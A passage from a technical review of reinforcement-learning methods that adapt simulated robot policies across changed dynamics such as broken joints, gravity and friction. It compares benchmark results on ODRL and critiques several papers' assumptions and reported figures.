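DARAIL also helped under stronger gravity, scoring 4,093 on the half cheetah, 3,472 on the ant and 4,409 on the walker. On the ant, it scored much higher than DARC had in the source, so the weighted task reward must have added something beyond copying. DARAIL did worse when Guo and colleagues replaced DARC's trajectories with those of an ordinary source-trained policy, so the demonstrations still matter.

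Across the broken source and four changes to gravity or density, DARAIL beat DARC in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were on the ant. In one of them, with gravity halved, DARAIL scored 990 and DARC 2,058. DARC had scored only 348 in the source, so DARAIL had very poor demonstrations to learn from. The ant gets one point per step for staying healthy, so it can score almost 1,000 by standing still for a full episode, and DARAIL's policy may have done little more than that.

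At least one set of these figures looks doubtful and may have been copied by mistake. The ant's average returns for DARC in the source, DARC in the target and DARAIL are the same under stronger gravity as under half the normal density, although their standard deviations differ.

### The same amount of target data

DARAIL takes one target step per 100 source steps during imitation, but it must first train DARC, which also needs target data. DARAIL's advantage could come from this extra data. To check, Guo and colleagues increased DARC's target transitions from 20,000 to 50,000, the same total that DARAIL uses.

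| Robot | DARC, 20,000 | DARC, 50,000 | DARAIL, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 4,133 | 4,037 | 7,067 |
| Ant | 4,280 | 4,342 | 4,752 |
| Walker | 2,669 | 2,538 | 4,366 |

More data made almost no difference to DARC. But DARAIL's return on the ant is 4,752 here, compared with 5,357 in the main results, and the paper does not explain why. The standard deviation is 872, about twice the remaining lead over DARC, so DARAIL's advantage on the ant is uncertain.

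The performance of weighted training depended heavily on the limits placed on the weights, which were 0.01 and 100 in the main tests. With wider or narrower limits, it did considerably worse on the half cheetah and walker, while DARAIL was less sensitive to the change.

### A bound that requires bounded weights

Guo and colleagues prove a bound on how far DARAIL's return in the target can fall short of the best policy's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

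B + ‖r‖ × [e + 2C_demo + 2W C_new + (6W + 1) Δ √(log(4/δ) / (2m))].

B is DARC's shortfall from its own best result in the source, including an entropy term, and e is the mismatch that remains after imitation. The two C terms measure how easily the discriminator can fit random labels. Δ limits the size of the discriminator's output, and ‖r‖ reflects how hard it is to build the task reward out of such discriminators. W is the largest importance weight and m is the number of demonstrations. Raising W from 5 to 100 makes the last term about 19 times as large, and offsetting that increase would take about 376 times as many demonstrations.

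The theorem requires W to be finite, but does not require the best target policy to be in DARC's no-exploit set. Guo and colleagues consider finite W a mild assumption, but a noise-free dead joint in the source violates it. Any state reached by moving that joint in the target has zero probability in the source, which makes the ratio infinite. The transitions that do occur in the source have finite weights, either 0 or 1, but reweighting them cannot recover outcomes that the source never produces.

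Gaussian noise does not fix this. In the one-joint example at u = 1 and σ = 0.1, a typical target transition has a weight of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the weights of rarer transitions have no upper bound. Capping the weights at 100 keeps training stable, but the weighted source data then no longer represent the target as the proof requires.

If the joint still responds to a fifth of its commands, the largest weight is 5. The assumption therefore holds for the ant and walker but not for the half cheetah and reacher, where the joint never responds.

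Even with a finite W, the proof also assumes that the best possible DARC policy performs as well in the source as the best target policy does in the target. In the one-joint example, the DARC policy earns about 0 per step and the target policy about 1, so a dead source joint breaks this assumption too. The theorem also compares the return over a whole episode with a mismatch averaged over single transitions, and it seems to lack a factor for the number of steps.

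The weights correct for differences between the domains in how likely an action is to lead to a given next state, but not in how often the policy reaches the current state. A full correction would multiply the weights of all earlier steps. Guo and colleagues tried products over 10 and 50 steps, which did worse than single-step weights. If the joint responds to a fifth of its commands, ten responses in a row have a combined weight of almost 10 million and occur about once in 10 million attempts.

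### Damage in the target remains the usual test

Recent tests still tend to put the damage in the target. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses standard recordings of undamaged robots as its source, restricts joints in the target and provides 5,000 target transitions per task. Good results in this setup may not carry over to a source with a broken joint.

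*MOBODY* (2025) argues that, when learning from recorded data, methods that correct rewards or discard transitions can explore little of the target. It instead learns a model of the target dynamics in which the policy can practise. The policy could then try out a joint that is dead in the source, as long as the target recordings show that joint moving.

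## 2024: a common benchmark for changed dynamics

By 2024 nobody could rank these methods, because nearly every paper had built its own altered robots. DARC was tested with a motor switched off, VGDF with restricted joints or resized limbs, and H2O with doubled gravity or reduced friction. Target data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 transitions, and some researchers used recordings while others used live simulators. If two methods each beat DARC on different robots with different amounts of data, the results do not show which is better. Lyu and colleagues therefore published ODRL, a common set of tasks with their own implementations of the main methods.

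### Five versions of a broken joint

Even tests with the same name differed. *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (2022) disabled the ankle or hip of one ant leg, but on the minitaur it disabled the motors of a whole leg. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* used "broken joint" to mean a joint with a limited range of rotation. The table lists the main versions.

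| What "broken" means | Damaged domain | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| One joint produces no torque | Target | DARC, DARS |
| One joint produces no torque, always or at 80% of steps | Source | DARAIL |
| A joint keeps about 1% of its range | Source | Wen and colleagues |
| A joint keeps about 1% of its range | Target | *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* |
| All joints of one kind keep 80%, 50% or 20% of their range | Target | Lyu and colleagues |

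A leg with a dead joint can fold under weight, but a leg with a joint limited to 1% of its range is nearly rigid at that joint and can still bear weight. The best gait might use the rigid leg as a prop but hold the limp one off the ground, so success with one kind of damage is weak evidence of success with the other.

ODRL's mildest restriction removes the outer fifth of a joint's range. A gait that never uses that part of the range is unchanged, and its divergence between the two domains is zero without any correction. A high score with a mildly restricted joint may therefore mean only that the gait did not need the lost range. A dead motor in a noise-free simulator, by contrast, changes the result of almost every command.

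The damaged domain matters too, as DARC's poor results with a broken source joint showed.

Wen and colleagues and *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup* (2026) both cut the range of the half cheetah's back thigh from 90° to 0.9°, but they appear to test opposite problems. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup* restricts the thigh in the target. Wen and colleagues took their target recordings from D4RL, whose robots are undamaged, so their restricted thigh apparently belongs to the source. ODRL's hardest version leaves the same joint 18°, twenty times as much.

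### The 122 tasks

In ODRL the standard robot is always the source and the altered one the target. Only one kind of change applies at a time.

| Robot | Change in the target | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, half cheetah, hopper, walker | Friction at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal | 16 |
| Same four | Gravity at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal | 16 |
| Same four | Restricted joints, two choices per robot at three levels | 24 |
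| Same four | Altered limbs or torso, two choices per robot at three levels | 24 |
| Ant in a maze | Six layouts in each of three sizes | 18 |
| Hand | Thumb and index finger keep 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of their range | 12 |
| Hand | Four fingers shrink to 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of their size | 12 |

The joint tasks come in easy, medium and hard versions, which leave the walking robots' joints 80%, 50% and 20% of their normal range. The ant's ankles, for example, normally turn between 30° and 70°, but only between 30° and 38° in the hard version. The restriction applies to all four of the ant's ankles at once, and to both of the walker's feet or both of its thighs. Because the left and right legs are restricted equally, no joint task requires the lopsided gait that a robot with one damaged leg may need.

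In the mazes, the ant's body is unchanged, and the ant earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. The simulated hand has 24 joints and must twirl a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball. ODRL's documentation also lists tasks for a robot arm called Sawyer, but the original paper does not include these tasks.

The source and target domains can each be a live simulator or a recording, which gives four combinations. DARC uses two live domains, DARA uses two recordings, and H2O originally combined a live source with a recorded target. Target recordings contain only 5,000 transitions (five full ant episodes) for the walking robots and the hand, and 10,000 for the mazes. Lyu and colleagues kept them small because existing offline methods can learn a good policy from a large target recording without using the source domain.

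SAC produced the recordings for the walking robots, but on the altered hand it learned nothing useful in 5 million steps. The hand recordings therefore came from DARC, which was trained with the help of the standard hand.

### What a score of 50 means

ODRL reports a normalised score as well as the return:

score = 100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random),

where J is the policy's return in the target, and the other two values are the returns of a random policy and an expert. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists these reference values for many of the tasks. For an ant in five times normal gravity, they are −325.6 and 6,226.89. A policy with a return of 3,000 then scores

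100 × (3,000 + 325.6) / (6,226.89 + 325.6) ≈ 50.8.

In half the normal gravity, the expert value is only 4,317.07, so the same return scores 71.6. An ant can earn about 1,000 points by standing still, which gives it a score of about 20 in strong gravity and 29 in weak gravity. A score in the twenties therefore does not prove that the ant has learned to walk.

Some expert values stay the same when the robot or its environment changes. The hopper has an expert value of 3,234.3 at every level of friction and gravity. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) lists 12,135 for a half cheetah with altered limbs, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same value for the ordinary half cheetah. The pen task uses 6,408.38 whether the thumb and index finger keep a quarter or an eighth of their range.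 With only an eighth, the hand may be unable to score 100 under any policy.

The values that do change can change a great deal. At a tenth of normal friction, the half cheetah's expert value is 41,696.55, so a return of 12,135 scores 30. The scores are therefore reliable for comparing methods on one task, but averaging them over tasks puts some robots at an arbitrary disadvantage.

### No method led everywhere

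In the main comparison, each method interacted directly with both domains, taking 1 million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target, with five random seeds. Running all 122 tasks would have taken too much computation, so Lyu and colleagues chose 24: 16 with the ant and walker, four mazes and four hand tasks at the easy level.

The benchmark compared DARC, VGDF and PAR with three versions of SAC. One trained on pooled data from the source and target domains, one used importance weights, and one trained in the source domain before being fine-tuned in the target.

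| Method | Ant and walker | Mazes | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Best overall | Failed | Failed |
| VGDF | About level with PAR | Failed | Poor |
| SAC, pooled data | Good on many changes | Failed | Poor |
| SAC, fine-tuned | Good on some, often weak on gravity and limb size | Failed | Poor |
| DARC | Mixed | Failed | Among the best two |
| SAC, importance weights | Often worse than DARC | Failed | Among the best two |

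Lyu and colleagues were surprised that SAC trained on pooled data succeeded, since this version does not measure how the domains differ. But it samples each target transition ten times as often as each source transition, because half of each training batch comes from the target, which has a tenth as much data. The critic also learns from real target rewards.

DARC and the importance-weighted SAC use target transitions only to train their classifiers. PAR, VGDF and the pooled SAC also train their policies on these transitions, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of that extra training. This makes DARC's good results on the hand more impressive, and its mixed results on the walking robots weaker evidence against the reward correction itself.

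ODRL's settings also differ from the theory. It fixes the entropy weight α at 0.2 and adds Δr with a weight of 1. In DARC's derivation, the weight on Δr equals α, so these runs penalise differences in dynamics five times as heavily as the derivation does. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt, because DARS generally did better with heavier weights.

Lyu and colleagues attribute PAR's failure on the hand to poor penalty estimates, and they often saw its critic severely overestimate returns. They suspect that VGDF's models could not learn the hand's complicated dynamics. The researchers who led PAR and VGDF both worked on ODRL, and they had developed their methods on the same four walking robots. This may have given the methods an advantage on those robots that did not extend to the hand or the mazes.

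Each method generally kept the same settings across tasks. PAR used β = 0.1 throughout, although its developers had found that the best value depended on the task. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed settings may explain some of the poor results. A designer with little target data could not tune each method thoroughly, so fixed settings are a fair test of how the methods work without tuning, but not of their best performance.

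### Scores on the joint tasks

The appendix shows the scores for individual tasks as bar charts without numerical labels on the bars. The table gives the highest number marked on each chart's scale, which roughly indicates the height of the tallest bar, including its error bar.

| Restricted joints and range left | Source | Target | Top of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, ankles, 50% | Live | Live | 120 |
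| Hopper, foot, 50% | Live | Live | 120 |
| Walker, feet, 50% | Live | Live | 100 |
| Half cheetah, feet, 20% | Live | Live | 80 |
| Hand with pen, thumb and index finger, 50% | Live | Live | 120 |
| Ant, ankles, 20% | Recorded | Live | 120 |
| Walker, feet, 20% | Recorded | Live | 80 |
| Hand with pen, thumb and index finger, 25% | Recorded | Live | 50 |
| Ant, ankles, 20% | Live | Recorded | 120 |
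| Walker, feet, 20% | Recorded | Recorded | 60 |

At least one method did well on most of the tasks with restricted joints. By contrast, the scale for a hopper with five times normal friction ends at 8, and the scale for an ant with legs a fifth of their normal length ends at 20 or 30, depending on the data. Restricted joints appear to be among the easier changes in the benchmark, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle a dead motor.

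The severity of a restriction is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Almost every method did quite well with the ant's ankles limited to 20% of their range, even when the target data was a small recording. The ant can still move forward using its hips, which may be why stiff ankles reduce performance so little. The pen task became much harder when the fingers lost more movement, presumably because the hand could no longer grip properly.

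### Better recordings did not guarantee better policies

Recordings from an expert in the source often led to worse target policies than recordings from a partly trained robot. An expert repeats a narrow range of movements that the altered robot may be unable to copy. A less skilled robot tries more varied actions, some of which may still work.

With a recorded source and a live target, RLPD was the strongest method on many tasks, even though it makes no correction for changed dynamics. It trains ten critics and normalises the signals inside each network to limit overestimated returns. It was also the only method that did consistently well across many of the hand tasks. Existing off-dynamics methods usually struggled with the hand, so Lyu and colleagues suggest building methods for it on RLPD instead of SAC.

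When the target was available only as recorded data, random target data rarely led to a meaningful score, and expert data sometimes did worse than data from a partly trained policy. Given expert source recordings, offline learners that lowered the estimated value of unfamiliar actions could outperform those that imitated the recorded actions, for example on the walker whose feet had only 20% of their normal range of motion.

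A method's return in the source did not predict its return in the target. On an ant with changed friction, VGDF earned a high return in the target but a low one in the source, while DARC and the importance-weighted SAC did the reverse. Most other methods did well in both. (The friction is half the normal value in the text but five times normal in the plot labels.) The comparison covers only two tasks, this one and a walker with restricted feet, but it rules out choosing between these methods by their simulated returns. A team with a real robot would have to test the candidates on the robot itself.

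### Re-runs in 2025 and 2026

Pooling has done less well in later tests with two recordings. *RIFT* (2026) repeated earlier runs of IQL, the offline method that avoids evaluating unseen actions, on an ant with changed gravity. IQL scored 10.1 with pooled data and 29.8 with one recording alone, apparently the one from the target. The earlier runs gave similar scores of 10.2 and 32.0. If the gravity was half normal, as the reference values in *Selective Transition Correction* suggest, a score of 10.1 is a return of about 140 and 29.8 is about 1,060. On that assumption, the policy trained on one recording did about as well as an ant standing still, and the pooled policy did far worse.

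This result probably differs from pooled SAC's success because SAC could test actions of uncertain value in the target environment. IQL had to learn without such tests and from far less target data.

*Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* (2025) compared offline methods over a set of gravity changes, again with five seeds. The total scores were 825 for plain IQL, 851 for DARA and 804 for Wen and colleagues' data filter. DARA's reward correction improved the total by only 3% on this kind of change, which no action can avoid. A newer method, OTDF, reached 1,161, so the source recordings contained useful data that the older methods did not exploit.

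The spread across five seeds can also understate the uncertainty. In *RIFT* every seed uses the same target recording, so the spread reflects variation in training but not in the choice of recording. With only 5,000 transitions, a different handful of episodes might change the result, and *RIFT* tests this separately.

Some papers still define their own tasks instead of using ODRL's, particularly for joInt changes. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation* takes the friction, gravity and body-shape changes for its walking robots from ODRL, and restricts joints only for the hand. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup* sets its own joint ranges.

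### Pushes, sudden faults and several faults at once

Each ODRL target has one fixed change that lasts for the whole experiment. No target includes pushes, a joint that fails halfway through an episode, a motor that produces zero torque, or a combination of changes such as a weak motor on a slippery floor. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that real robots can face several changes together and that their tests mainly transfer policies from one simulator to another. In the documentation, they promise more real-world tasks.

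The protocol also doesn't test emergencies, because every method that can interact with the altered robot gets 100,000 steps on it. Jayasinghe and colleagues froze the original policy and tested faults that appeared only after training. They weakened the motors to 40–90% of their strength, added constant errors to the commands, raised body mass by up to 60% and more than doubled joint damping.

Robustness suites cover more of these cases. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, assembled more than 60 tasks with walking robots, robot arms, hands and teams of controllers. They mention only one earlier suite built specifically for robustness, RRLS, which has six tasks and changes only the environment. Robust Gymnasium can disturb three parts of the loop:

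- what the policy observes, including the reward,
- the action, after the policy has chosen it,
- the environment, for example its gravity, wind or the robot's shape.

The disturbances can be random or chosen by an adversary, and users can combine them or switch them on at intervals. A dead motor fits the second type, and starting that disturbance at step 500 would simulate a motor that fails mid-episode.

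Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the half cheetah's observations or actions. The returns of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the noise appeared only after training. The returns of OMPO, a method designed for changed dynamics, also dropped significantly on an ant with varying gravity and wind. The researchers also let a language model choose false observations for an ant. These did more damage than random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500.

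These tests measure how well a policy withstands disturbance, whereas ODRL measures how well a method uses a small amount of target data. Gu and colleagues did not test DARC, VGDF or PAR, so the methods that lead on ODRL have no comparable results under sudden or combined faults. *MSK-Bench* (2026) extends these tests to simulated bodies driven by muscles, with noisy actions, noisy observations and randomised dynamics.

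For pushes, the average return can hide whether the robot recovers and how fast, which matter most. *ADP* (2026) gave a simulated humanoid sudden changes in velocity from four directions, including a sideways one of 3 m/s, and measured recovery time. Its policy recovered in about half the time of one trained to imitate the style of recorded movements. The researchers also repeatedly pushed a real humanoid as it walked, and it recovered, though this was a demonstration without a success rate.

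## Selecting and rewriting simulator data to fit the target

Several of the highest scores on ODRL's tasks come from methods that change the training data instead of the reward. A source transition records a state, an action and a next state, and after a joint fails, that action may no longer lead to that next state. A method can alter the command before a live simulator executes it or, if the data is already recorded, relabel the action, discard the transition or change the value that the critic gives to the next state.

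### Changing the simulator's commands

Grounded action transformation, which Hanna and Stone introduced in 2017, makes the simulator itself behave more like the target. It needs two learned models. One trains on target data and predicts the next state that a command would produce there. The other trains on simulator data and works backwards, from a state and a desired next state to the command that would connect them in the simulator. When the policy chooses action a, the simulator executes

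a′ = inverse_source(s, forward_target(s, a)).

The policy trains in this altered simulator with the ordinary task reward. Hanna and Stone used the method on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, which then walked about 43% faster than it did with a leading hand-coded gait.

In the one-joint example with a dead joint in the target, the forward model predicts that the joint stays at x after any command, so the inverse model always returns zero. The healthy simulator then moves like the damaged robot. The policy's commands to that joint have no effect and add no penalty, whereas DARC would penalise the policy for them.

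The transformation cannot help if the dead joint is in the simulator, because no command makes it move. It can partly imitate stronger gravity by adding torque while the robot's feet are on the ground, but no motor can make a robot fall faster in mid-air.

Because the errors of the two models add up, Desai, Durugkar and colleagues (2020) trained the transformation as a policy of its own. In their method, GARAT, a discriminator compares transitions from the altered simulator with transitions from the target, and the transformation earns more reward when the discriminator cannot tell them apart. Like DARAIL, GARAT uses imitation from observation, but it imitates the target's response to a command rather than a good gait.

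### Keeping the transitions that fit

A recording cannot replay a different command, so most offline methods select transitions instead. IGDF, the data filter of Wen and colleagues, learns a score

h(s, a, s′) = exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s′)),

where φ and ψ are networks that each output a list of numbers. Training pairs a state and action from the target with the true next state and with several next states from the source recording. The loss is

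−log [h(true next state) / sum of h over all the candidates].

IGDF then drops source transitions that score below a cutoff and multiplies the critic's error on each remaining transition by its score. It leaves the rewards unchanged.

The wrong candidates come from arbitrary moments in the source recording, so the network can reject most of them by posture alone. If the joint's position has a standard deviation of 1 across the recording, a wrong candidate is typically off by about 1 or more. A joint that has lost a tenth of its strength ends up only 0.1 from where it should be, and the network gets little training in detecting differences that small.

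OTDF, the method of *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint* (2025), measures the gap between source and target transitions with optimal transport instead of a trained network. Optimal transport finds the plan for turning one collection of points into another that has the smallest total distance between matched points. OTDF defines the distance between two transitions as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It keeps the source transitions that match closely and gives them more weight in the critic's loss. It also adds a term to the policy's loss that keeps the policy's actions close to those in the target recording.

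For the half cheetah, each list has 40 numbers: 17 for the state, six for the action and 17 for the next state. Suppose they are all about 1 in size. If a dead joint changes one of them by 1, the cost is about 0.012. If the joint works but the source robot is in a different posture, which changes five numbers by 1 in both the state and the next state, the cost is about 0.11. OTDF may therefore detect an unfamiliar posture more easily than a dead joint.

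*Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the next states that follow the same state and action in the source and the target. Its method, CompFlow, uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into a realistic sample. One flow trains on plentiful source data to turn noise into the source's next state. A second flow trains on scarce target data to move that state to where the target would have put it, so it has to learn only the difference between the domains. If a command of 1 moves the source's joint by 1, the second flow shifts the joint's position by 1 when the target's joint is dead, and by 0.1 when that joint has lost a tenth of its strength.

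CompFlow uses this distance to discard source transitions with large gaps. It also steers exploration in the target towards places where the gap is large, so it needs live access to the damaged robot.

### LoDADA compares the domains cluster by cluster

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that a single classifier for all the data can miss places where the domains agree. Its method, LoDADA, starts with two recordings:

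1. Sort the target's next states into clusters, usually 30 or 50.
2. Assign each source transition to the cluster nearest its next state, and discard it if that cluster is too far away.
3. In each cluster, train a classifier to tell source from target by the state and action alone. Its output gives d, an estimate of log(source probability / target probability), for each source transition.
4. Rank the clusters by their average d. Keep the best-matching 90% of source transitions in the lowest third of clusters, 80% in the middle third and 70% in the highest.
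5. Train IQL on the remaining source transitions and the target recording.

The critic's loss is

(squared error on target data) + exp(−d̂) × (squared error on source data),

where d̂ is d rescaled to run from −1 for the best match to 0 for the worst. The weights therefore run from 2.7 down to 1, so even the worst remaining source transition counts as much as a target transition. As in OTDF, the policy's loss includes a term for imitating the target recording.

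The classifiers cannot distinguish a difference in dynamics from a difference in behaviour. If a posture is four times as common in the source data, as in the earlier example for DARC, d is 1.4 even when the dynamics are identical. DARC's second classifier removes this effect, but LoDADA has no equivalent.

The classifiers also have few target examples. In six representative clusters, the target supplied between 59 and 251 transitions and the source between 1,431 and 82,304. The training losses are low (0.018 to 0.034 on the half cheetah), which means that the classifier separates the two recordings almost perfectly, perhaps because it has memorised the few target transitions. In that case, d contains little information about how much the dynamics differ. The paper, however, takes the low losses as a sign of stability.

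### What LoDADA's totals cover

LoDADA's main comparison covers 32 tasks: four walking robots, each with four levels of gravity and four of friction. The source recordings contain a million transitions from partly trained policies, and the target recordings contain 5,000. None of these tasks has a broken or restricted joint. Restricted joints appear only in a separate test, where a simulated hand twirls a pen or opens a door with a medium or hard restriction on its thumb and index finger.

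The table gives total scores, with standard errors calculated from the spread across five seeds, assuming the tasks are independent. DmC generates extra transitions with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic samples.

| Method | Gravity and friction, 32 tasks | Restricted fingers, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, pooled data | 894.8 ± 16 | 162.0 ± 6 |
| DARA | 886.8 ± 15 | 154.7 ± 5 |
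| IGDF | 917.0 ± 21 | 159.7 ± 8 |
| OTDF | 1,007.1 ± 16 | 171.2 ± 6 |
| DmC | 1,045.0 ± 15 | 159.8 ± 4 |
| LoDADA | 1,207.1 ± 10 | 207.4 ± 12 |

DARA here is IQL with rewards corrected by two classifiers. The correction made no measurable difference, since the gap of 8 points is well within the noise. On single tasks, the standard deviation can be as large as the score. For the half cheetah in five times normal gravity, IQL scored 20.9 with a standard deviation of 21.5, and DARA scored 32.4 with a standard deviation of 18.5.

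DARA was unlikely to help because no action avoids a change in gravity, and the reward correction could change the reward by at most 1 per step. DARA limits the correction to between −10 and 10, and it was given a weight of 0.1.

LoDADA's lead is too large to be explained by variation between random seeds, but nearly half of its lead over IQL comes from three of the 32 tasks. The benefit of its classifiers is also uneven. Across eight tasks, the full method scored a total of 316.4, compared with 298.7 when a simple distance replaced the classifiers. About 12 points of that 18-point difference came from the ant in a tenth of normal gravity. On the other seven tasks, the classifiers added less than one point each on average.

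The results for restricted fingers also depend on tuning. LoDADA's number of clusters and strength of imitation vary by task, and the main results often use the better settings. For opening a door with the medium restriction, LoDADA scored 55.1 and IQL scored 40.2, but other settings lowered LoDADA's score to 45.1 or 42.7. A designer with only a recording would have to try the policies on the damaged hand to find out which setting was better.

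### Relabelling the action

Selection throws away data that might be useful with a different label. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* instead keeps the source's next state and estimates which action would have produced it in the target. Its method, STC, learns three models from the target recording: an inverse model that predicts the action from two consecutive states, a reward model and a forward model.

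For each source transition, the inverse model supplies a new action â. The reward becomes

r + 0.5 × (slope of the reward model at a) · (â − a),

which accounts for a change in the torque penalty, for example. The forward model then predicts the next state for both actions. STC accepts the new label if

error with â < λ × error with a,

and otherwise keeps the original transition. The critic trains on the result with an ordinary squared error. The policy maximises the critic's estimates while imitating recorded actions, especially those with high estimated values.

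Relabelling actions works well for a weak joint. If the target joint has half the strength of the source joint, it needs twice the command to make the same movement, so a source command of 0.4 should be relabelled as 0.8. A source command of 1 would need a label of 2, which the motor cannot produce. If the target joint is dead, no label is correct, because the joint cannot reach the recorded next state. The relabelled transition would then train the critic as if a useless command moved the joint.

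If the joint is dead in the source instead, it stays still after a command of 1, and STC can correctly relabel that command as zero. Grounded action transformation can reproduce a dead joint in the target but can't compensate for one in the source, so the two methods complement each other. However, STC's corrected data contain no examples of the joint being used.

STC's forward model is meant to catch bad labels, but its test is loose. The paper describes the test as accepting only clear improvements, yet sets λ to 1 or 5. At λ = 5, STC accepts a label even when its error is almost five times the original error.

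The theory does not show that relabelling helps either. It assumes that the source and target dynamics differ by at most ε and proves that the corrected data differ from the target data by at most κ + ε, where κ reflects the error of the inverse model. This bound is never smaller than the original ε.

The tests changed gravity or the size of a limb or torso, but did not restrict any joints. Over 24 tasks with 5,000 target transitions, STC scored 1,045, OTDF 818, IQL 678 and DARA 671. STC was best on 18. With 100,000 target transitions, it still led on both hopper tasks, but on a walker with a changed body it scored 67.4, below IQL at 75.6 and DARA at 79.1. Relabelling may do more harm than good once the target recording is large enough.

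### What a model of five episodes can get wrong

Five thousand transitions are only five full episodes for a walking robot, and consecutive transitions are very similar. A model of the target trained on them has no data on postures the recorded robot never reached. It may also fail to separate the effect of a command from the effect of a posture. If the recorded policy always pushed hard with the left hip when the torso tilted left, the data contain no examples of a weaker push in that posture.

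STC's inverse and forward models train on the same five episodes, so checking one against the other can miss errors they share. LoDADA doesn't model the dynamics, so it avoids wildly wrong predictions. But it discards source transitions that end far from any target cluster, and those transitions might have filled gaps in the target recording.

Dual-robust learning (DROCO), the method of Qiao and colleagues whose theory uses the Wasserstein distance, trains several target models and relies on the most pessimistic. The critic's training target for a source transition is

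r + γ × [V(s′) − β × (V(s′) − lowest V among the predicted next states)].

At β = 1, the critic uses only the lowest prediction, and at β = 0 it uses the source's own next state. For source transitions, the critic is trained with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few wildly wrong predictions cannot dominate training. Target transitions keep their normal values and a squared loss.

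The best β varied between tasks and was 0.1 for one hopper, which leaves 90% of the weight on the source's next state. Qiao and colleagues conclude that taking the lowest prediction underestimates values more often than it overestimates them. They also prove a bound on the overestimation, but it is loose. If each model's error is 0.05 in total variation and γ = 0.99, the bound for five models allows a next state's value to be overestimated by 41 times the largest reward. The bound grows with the number of models, even though taking the lowest of more predictions can only reduce the estimate.

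In the main tests, the source robot had restricted joints and the target robot was healthy. DROCO suits this direction because its penalty can become a bonus. For example, a joint may hardly move in the source but be able to move the robot forward in the target. If all the models predict that movement, the predicted states are worth more than the recorded one, so the critic raises the value of the command. DROCO scored 1,105 over 16 tasks, compared with 970 for OTDF, 925 for IQL and 923 for DARA, and had the best score on nine of them.

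Qiao and colleagues also changed the target robot after training. A hopper policy trained with IGDF lost 41% of its return under a medium joint restriction and 72% under a hard one. On the half cheetah, a mild joint restriction reduced DROCO's score by 19%, from 67.4 to 54.4, while IGDF and OTDF lost more than half of theirs. With mildly altered limbs, DROCO lost 42%, OTDF 62% and IGDF 79%. The source data already came from a robot with restricted joints, which probably made the joint test easier than the limb test.

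### Matching whole pieces of a run

A single transition may fit the target even when the movement around it does not. *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* therefore selects longer pieces of the source recording. Its method, TAF-DT, trains a transformer to choose each action from a window of recent states and actions. Each step in the window also has an advantage label, which estimates how much better its action was than usual.

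An encoder turns each state into a shorter list of numbers. TAF-DT keeps the source pieces whose encoded states have a distribution closest to that of the target pieces. It then uses optimal transport to compare the remaining transitions with target transitions, and gives each one a weight proportional to exp(−ηc), where c is its rescaled cost and η is a constant. The transformer's loss is

(weighted squared error on recorded actions) + (penalty for leaving the target's behaviour) − α × (critic's value of the chosen actions).

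Both selection steps matter when joints are restricted. On one hopper task, TAF-DT scored 66.5, compared with 64.2 without the transport weights and 17.3 without the selection of pieces. Transitions with a low transport cost were evidently not enough when they came from unsuitable movements.

Across 36 tasks with restricted joints in the target, TAF-DT scored 1,901 to OTDF's 1,548 and was the best method on 24. Its lead over OTDF was larger with altered bodies (2,078 to 1,274) and smaller with changed gravity (1,347 to 1,161).

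Some of these figures need checking. The main results are supposed to average five seeds, but five entries have the same mean and standard deviation as single-seed results from a separate test of α. Each of the five matches the result for the α that worked best on that task. For a hopper with an altered body, the main table lists 93.5, which the separate test reached at α = 5, while the recommended α = 3.5 gave 56.5. Using the recommended setting for all five entries would lower the total by only about 38 points, but other entries may have the same problem.

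### How much comes from the target recording

The pattern in LoDADA's table recurs in the other comparisons. The last column gives the score of the method that each paper proposed.

| Change between domains | Tasks | IQL, pooled | DARA | OTDF | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity and friction | 32 | 895 | 887 | 1,007 | LoDADA, 1,207 |
| Limb or torso size | 16 | 367 | 382 | 451 | LoDADA, 598 |
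| Maze layout | 12 | 763 | 576 | 715 | LoDADA, 815 |
| Gravity and body size | 24 | 678 | 671 | 818 | STC, 1,045 |
| Restricted joints in the source | 16 | 925 | 923 | 970 | DROCO, 1,105 |
| Restricted joints in the target | 36 | 1,193 | 1,220 | 1,548 | TAF-DT, 1,901 |

DARA is within about 4% of IQL everywhere except the mazes, where it is much worse. Correcting the rewards added only about 2% even when the target had restricted joints, which a policy can partly avoid using.

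None of the main comparisons includes a policy trained on the target recording alone. That baseline matters because OTDF, LoDADA and TAF-DT all reward the policy for staying close to the target's recorded behaviour, which may already be quite good. On an ant with restricted joints and an expert target recording, TAF-DT scored 88.7, 89.9 and 88.5 with three source recordings of different quality, so the source seems to have contributed little.

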